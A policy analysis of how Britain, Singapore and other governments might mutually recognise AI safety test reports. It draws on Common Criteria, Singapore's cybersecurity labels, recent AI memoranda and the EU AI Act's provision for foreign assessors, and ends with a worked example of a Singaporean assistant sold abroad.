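### What a recognition agreement contains

An agreement on ordinary goods usually settles five things. Britain and Singapore have no such agreement for AI, but one on data leaks from chatbots might look like this:

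- *Covered products:* the agreement covers chatbots that answer questions from an organisation's records. It leaves out agents that can change those records.
- *Designated bodies:* each government names the testers whose work counts, and answers for their competence. Singapore could name firms that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited for leak tests. Britain has no equivalent list yet.
- *What the other country accepts:* this can be a test report, a certificate or an approval. If Britain accepts only the report, it takes six leaks in 500 attempts as fact and applies its own limit.
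- *Surveillance:* each government rechecks the testers it named, and either can still test a chatbot that is already on sale.
- *Suspension and withdrawal:* a government that doubts a foreign tester can challenge it before a joint committee, and stop accepting its reports in the meantime. Either government can leave the agreement after a notice period.

Surveillance would take more work for chatbots than for kettles, because a supplier can change a chatbot overnight. The agreement would have to state which changes invalidate a report, such as a new underlying model or a new connection to patient records, and require the supplier to announce those changes.

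### Common Criteria, an agreement that became narrower

The best precedent for software is the Common Criteria arrangement on the security of IT products. Five countries, including Britain and the United States, signed the first version in 1998.

Suppose a company makes a firewall. It lists the firewall's intended security features, and a laboratory checks them. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which the other members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* distinguishes members that issue certificates from those that only accept them, so a country can benefit from the arrangement without running its own certification scheme. In 2019 Britain stopped issuing certificates and Singapore started.

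Each certificate states how closely evaluators examined the product, on a scale of seven assurance levels. At level 1, they mostly test whether the product's functions work as described. Level 2 adds a review of the design and a search for weaknesses, and by level 4 they also examine source code. Level 7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level means closer scrutiny, not necessarily better security. A firewall can earn a high level even if its developer claims very little for it, because evaluators check only those claims.

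Experts from other member countries also periodically watch a national body handle a real certification from start to finish. The body can lose its right to issue recognised certificates if it does the job badly.

Even with these checks, the members decided to recognise less than they did until 2014, when they accepted certificates up to level 4. Under the current rule, set out in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, they recognise levels 1 and 2 for any product. They recognise certificates up to level 4 only if the product follows a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and checks that an international technical group has written for one type of product. If a firewall has a level 4 certificate but no such profile, other members treat it as level 2.

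The members made this change because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. Closer scrutiny depends more on the evaluator's judgement, so other countries find it harder to tell what a certificate is worth. AI testing has the same problem. An expert who spends a week attacking the hospital assistant will probably find more than a fixed set of 500 prompts would, but a foreign hospital can interpret the fixed set's results more easily. If AI testing follows the same path, governments will recognise the routine tests first and keep repeating the expert ones.

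Recognition doesn't guarantee a sale either. Members can refuse a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. American national security agencies generally buy only products that meet profiles approved by the American scheme, so a firewall with a valid foreign certificate may still need another evaluation.

The other weakness is that certification is slow. Approval takes months, and a certificate covers one version of a product. The maker can use a shorter review for minor changes, but a major change requires a new evaluation.

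The arrangement also has to operate alongside the EU's newer certification scheme, which is based on Common Criteria. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, has published procedures for running the two together. A government that joins an international AI arrangement should expect similar work if its neighbours later build a regional one.

### Singapore's cybersecurity labels

Singapore already has a recognition arrangement with Britain for a different kind of technology, consumer devices that connect to the internet. Its Cyber Security Agency gives products such as smart lights and cameras a label with one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) describes the four levels:

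| Level | What the product needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Unique default passwords, a way to report security flaws, and software updates |
| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of a European standard, ETSI EN 303 645 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus secure design and a check of the software by an approved laboratory |
| 4 | Level 3, plus simulated attacks by an approved laboratory |

The two governments exchanged the memorandum on 22 October 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and United Kingdom's Memorandum of Understanding on mutual recognition* records it as in force from 1 January 2026. Britain now treats any product with a Singapore label as meeting the security requirements of its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. In return, the maker of a product that complies with the British Act must still apply for Singapore's Level 1 label, but can use a simplified application. For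 a higher level, the maker has to give Singapore more evidence.

This exchange is lopsided but reasonable, because the British Act has only three requirements and they match Level 1. The maker can't use a universal default password, and must tell buyers how to report security problems and how long updates will continue. Anyone can check these by trying a password and reading the leaflet, and checking whether the leaflet contains an email address involves no sampling error.

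The arrangement also gives a largely voluntary Singaporean label legal weight under the compulsory British Act. Singapore requires the label only for Wi-Fi routers. A voluntary AI test in Singapore could therefore one day satisfy a compulsory British rule, if Britain had one that was specific enough.

Singapore's arrangement with South Korea is more balanced. South Korea has three levels, called Lite, Basic and Standard, and requires laboratory testing at all of them. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany*, Singapore treats Basic and above as Level 3, and South Korea treats Level 3 and above as Basic. The governments presumably matched the levels there because Singapore's own laboratory checks start at Level 3. As with Common Criteria, testing beyond the matched level earns no extra recognition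 abroad, so a camera that withstood simulated attacks in Singapore counts only as Basic in South Korea.

Japan later became the fifth partner, after Finland, Germany, South Korea and Britain, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*. Manufacturers with one country's label can apply for the other's through a shorter process. Finland ended its own labelling scheme in July 2025, so in practice it no longer takes part. An AI agreement could lose a partner in the same way. Two of the three countries in question have renamed their testing institutes since 2025, and the American institute's public reporting has been paused.

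### What the AI agreements commit governments to

Britain has signed or proposed several international agreements on AI safety since 2024. None of their published terms requires a government to accept another government's evaluation.

**Singapore.** The memorandum that Britain and Singapore signed in November 2024 covers research, international standards, information sharing and testing. According to MDDI, the testing work involves jointly developing frameworks for evaluating AI throughout its life. The two countries also planned to agree on how to handle shared information and intellectual property, which they would need to do before either could send the other a confidential report. This work prepares them to share methods, the second of the five levels of acceptance, and perhaps to share test data later.

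**The United States.** The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises a British-American memorandum of 1 April 2024, which set up a partnership between the two countries' institutes. The minister's statement to UK Parliament (2024) lists more specific plans, including a shared approach to evaluating models and at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The joint test was easier to carry out and verify than a general promise to cooperate, and the institutes completed it within eight months by testing Llama with Singapore.

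In September 2025 the two governments added a Technology Prosperity Deal. On AI, the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) mentions exchanging good practice in measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models and exchanging staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, which contains the deal's text, calls the two governments "Participants", the word British officials use instead of "Parties" when they don't intend to create a treaty.

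Informal cooperation can also stop without anyone breaking an agreement. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked developers not to give UK AISI their unreleased models, and had then changed its mind.

**Canada.** The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 is the only one of these agreements that names recognition as a purpose. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will work on compatible standards so that each can recognise appropriate security practices. Practices are what an organisation does, such as controlling who can reach a model's parameters, so this is closer to recognising a management system than a test score. The two countries agreed only to explore coordinated evaluations, but a later agreement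 could extend recognition to test reports.

**The Paris Call.** The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) came out of a meeting hosted by President Macron on 9 November 2026. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. They also hope that the Network will make methods and results more comparable.

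This could help a foreign reader more than the bilateral memoranda do. If Britain and Japan both publish the model version, number of attempts and success rate in the same places, a third country can compare their reports without asking either for help. But the signatories keep the right to decide what is sensitive, and they don't promise to act on one another's findings. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that they set no shared risk limits.

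Britain appears to have joined the Paris call shortly after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day of the meeting, lists six countries, not including Britain, and states that the declaration was open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, from a day later, lists nine, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither Singapore nor the United States is on either list, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting.

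**The Manchester Compact** is still a proposal. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on four "guardrails", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should be a force for good. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

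The guardrail on independent checks could lead to recognition if governments also agreed on whose experts to accept. They haven't done so yet. Singapore isn't a member of the G20, so it would need an invitation to help write the text. Burnham has also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. A government with no testing institute might find that help more useful than a recognition agreement, because it could ask UK AISI to test for the risks it cares about instead of accepting a report someone else commissioned.

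Common Criteria has no binding force in law, and the British deal on cybersecurity labels is a memorandum rather than a treaty. Both work because they refer to written requirements, named certificates and bodies with authority to issue or accept them. Without those, a regulator would have nothing to recognise even under a binding AI treaty, so the lack of a treaty isn't the main obstacle.

### The EU's provision for foreign assessors

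British and Singaporean firms that sell AI systems in the EU are subject to its AI Act, which requires an outside assessment of some high-risk systems by a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has designated for the job. Article 39 of the Act lets assessors from outside the EU do this work if their country has an agreement with the EU and they either meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 39*.

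A British firm therefore can't apply until its government has negotiated an agreement, however good its testers are. The Act's introductory text does support mutual recognition of assessment results from competent bodies, in line with the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* shows. But that support doesn't guarantee recognition for any particular country. Neither Britain nor Singapore seems to have an agreement with the EU that covers AI assessors. Britain asked for mutual recognition of product assessments in its trade talks after Brexit, and the EU refused.

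Even if Singapore got an agreement under Article 39, a Singaporean body would assess products against the EU's requirements, not against AI Verify or the Starter Kit. A company in Singapore would gain a local assessor who knows its product and can speak to its engineers in the same time zone.

Article 39 also doesn't apply to many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, because the Act lets suppliers assess these themselves, without a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the procedure assigned to a system affects the requirements for the body that assesses it. A body that qualified for one kind of assessment might not qualify for another. Article 39 doesn't cover frontier models either, because the AI Office supervises those directly, so UK AISI couldn't use it to make the office accept its findings.

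Large firms can take the simpler route of setting up a subsidiary in an EU country and applying for designation there, as BSI did in the Netherlands for other products. That is expensive for a firm of twenty people, so without an agreement, large testers will have an advantage in the European market.

### The argument for "test once, accept everywhere"

Supporters of mutual recognition often want a company to test a product once and sell it everywhere. The argument depends on four premises:

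1. Repeating a competent test costs money and finds little that is new.
2. A competent tester abroad would get about the same result as one at home.
3. The result still describes the product that people in the second country will use.
4. The second country can judge the result by its own requirements.

If all four premises are true, the second test is a waste. The argument is mostly sound for kettles, but each premise is only partly true for AI.

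Tests in Singapore's pilot took up to 100 hours each. At that rate, a small company that had to repeat a test in ten countries could spend 1,000 hours on testing, about half a year's work for one person. The company might well skip the smaller markets, leaving hospitals there with fewer products to choose from.

A second test sometimes finds a great deal, though, as the institutes' joint maths exercise did. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to check some reports, not all. If governments jointly repeated one test in ten, chosen at random, they would fairly quickly catch a tester whose work was often faulty, and nine companies out of ten would pay for only one test.

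Mutual recognition might lower testing standards to those of the weakest tester. If every member accepts every designated testing firm, a supplier with a poor product will look for the firm that finds the fewest faults, and careful firms will lose customers to careless ones.

This could happen even if every tester were honest and equally skilled. Suppose an assistant leaks data in 1.2 per cent of attempts in the long run, and the limit is below 1 per cent. In a test of 500 attempts, the assistant has about a 28 per cent chance of leaking four times or fewer and passing by luck. If the supplier hires five firms in five countries, the chance that at least one reports a pass is about 81 per cent. The supplier can then show buyers a passing report and withhold the failing ones.

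Governments can make it harder to hide failed tests by requiring testers to register each test before it starts and to list all previous tests of the same version. A buyer would then see the four failures as well as the one pass. Lenient testers are harder to deal with. Common Criteria's members inspect one another's certifiers, but governments have barely begun to compare AI testing firms on tasks with known answers. Until they do, a country that accepts all of another's designated firms is taking a larger risk than it would for household products such as kettles. This seems the best reason for caution.

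An evaluation report on version 4.1 of an assistant may mislead someone who buys version 4.2. The supplier can freeze the version it sells abroad and publish the model file's hash, but only if it controls the model. Many suppliers rent access to a developer's model, which the developer may retire within a year. A recognition agreement could give reports an expiry date and require a short repeat test after each change listed in the agreement. This would take more work than renewing a household appliance's certificate, but far less than repeating the full evaluation.

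Differences in language and use are a bigger obstacle. The joint tests found that safeguards can be weaker outside English, and an assistant that handles refunds well may handle patients badly, even in the same language. Britain could treat these as "national differences", as the scheme for kettles does, and send Singapore's testers a set of prompts about the National Health Service. But the testers would need people who could judge the answers, and a firm in Singapore may know little about how British hospitals book X-rays.

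An agreement limited to test reports lets each country apply its own limit on risk. This addresses the objection that countries tolerate different risks, which is probably the most common objection to mutual recognition and the easiest to answer.

That works only if both countries want the same figure. A British regulator might care mainly about how serious a leak is and treat a leaked diagnosis as worse than a leaked phone number. If the Singapore report gives only the total number of leaks, the regulator can't apply any limit of its own. The tester would have to record what each leak revealed.

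The slogan is therefore too broad for AI applications, but the objections don't justify repeating entire tests. Most of them concern particular parts of a test, such as the language of the prompts, and leave the rest usable. A defensible approach is to run the common part of a test once, have each country add its own requirements, and recheck a sample.

### What Britain and Singapore would still need

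The cybersecurity labels suggest that the two governments can reach an agreement when the subject is narrow enough. For leak tests on chatbots, they would be missing at least the following:

- *A written requirement.* Neither country has a legal limit on how often a chatbot may leak data. They could begin with a requirement in public procurement, where a government can set terms for its own purchases without a new law.
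- *A specified test.* IMDA's Starter Kit is too flexible for this. An agreement would need a minimum number of attempts, rules on follow-up messages and a check on the judge model.
- *British testers to designate.* Britain would have to accredit firms for this task, which its government thought premature in 2025.
- *A duty to report changes.* The supplier would have to tell buyers in both countries when it replaced the model or altered the filters.
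- *Someone to sign and run it.* British responsibility for assurance has been unclear since the government broke up DSIT. UK AISI has the expertise but doesn't deal with ordinary products.

Only the last condition is mainly political. The others are technical or administrative, and Britain and Singapore could start work on them under their existing memorandum. Singapore's proposed standard on testing generative AI might provide much of the method. A hospital would find an agreement on leaks alone easier to use than the Paris Call, though it would look unambitious by comparison.

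The United States would be harder to include because NIST can describe a good test but can't order an agency or a company to accept one. An American agreement would therefore need another department with power over purchases or products.

### A Singaporean assistant goes abroad

Suppose a Singapore company sells a customer-service assistant that answers shoppers' questions about orders and refunds in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. One of the firms that the AI Verify Foundation has accredited tests it and reports that:

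- the assistant answered 285 of 300 questions correctly;
- 500 attempts to extract another customer's order produced no leaks;
- 4 of 200 prompt injections succeeded; and
- the assistant refused all of 200 harmful requests.

The company offers the assistant to a British hospital, for answering patients' questions about appointments, and to an American federal agency that pays benefits. Neither has to accept the report, but it would be foolish to ignore it.

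Failures found in one country's tests are more likely to apply in another than passes are. If four prompt injections succeeded in Singapore, they will probably succeed in London against the same version, so the hospital can give the list to the company and ask for a fix before spending anything. If 500 attempts produced no leaks, the true leak rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, but only for an assistant connected to a shop's order system. The hospital would connect it to patient records through different software with different permissions. It could keep the 500 prompts, replace "order" with "appointment", and run them again.

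The accuracy figure is nearly useless to both buyers. An assistant's accuracy in explaining a shop's refund policy is weak evidence that it will send a hospital patient to the right clinic. Each buyer needs new questions, new answer keys and staff who know the subject. Each also needs to test the assistant in its own users' languages, which would include Spanish for the agency and might include Polish or Urdu for the hospital.

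| Evidence from Singapore | British hospital | US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, training records and incident plans | Reuse | Reuse, arranged under NIST's four functions |
| Successful prompt injections | Reuse as a list of faults, and retest after the fix | Same |
| Leak test | Reuse the prompts, and run them on a copy of the hospital's system with invented patients | Reuse the prompts, and run them on a copy of the agency's system with invented claimants |
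| Answers about orders and refunds | Replace with questions about appointments | Replace with questions about benefits |
| Harmful requests | Reuse the general ones, and add messages from patients in distress | Reuse the general ones, and add tests for political neutrality |

The last row includes a presidential order of July 2025 that requires American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A Singaporean tester would be unlikely to think of this requirement. The hospital's concern is that British law may treat the assistant as a medical device if it answers patients who ask how urgently they need care. The company would then need a kind of evidence that customer-service tests don't provide.

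Before relying on any part of the report, both buyers should check that their product is the same as the one tested. They could take 100 questions that the assistant answered correctly in Singapore and ask them again on a test copy connected to the shop's data. A few wrong answers would be normal, because the assistant's answers vary. Fifteen would suggest that the company had changed the model or the filters since the test.

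The hospital and the agency can do all of this without waiting for their governments. They would still have to decide for themselves whether the accredited firm in Singapore was competent, which a hospital's procurement team is poorly placed to judge. If Britain had designated the firm under an agreement, the team could spend its time on the questions about appointments.
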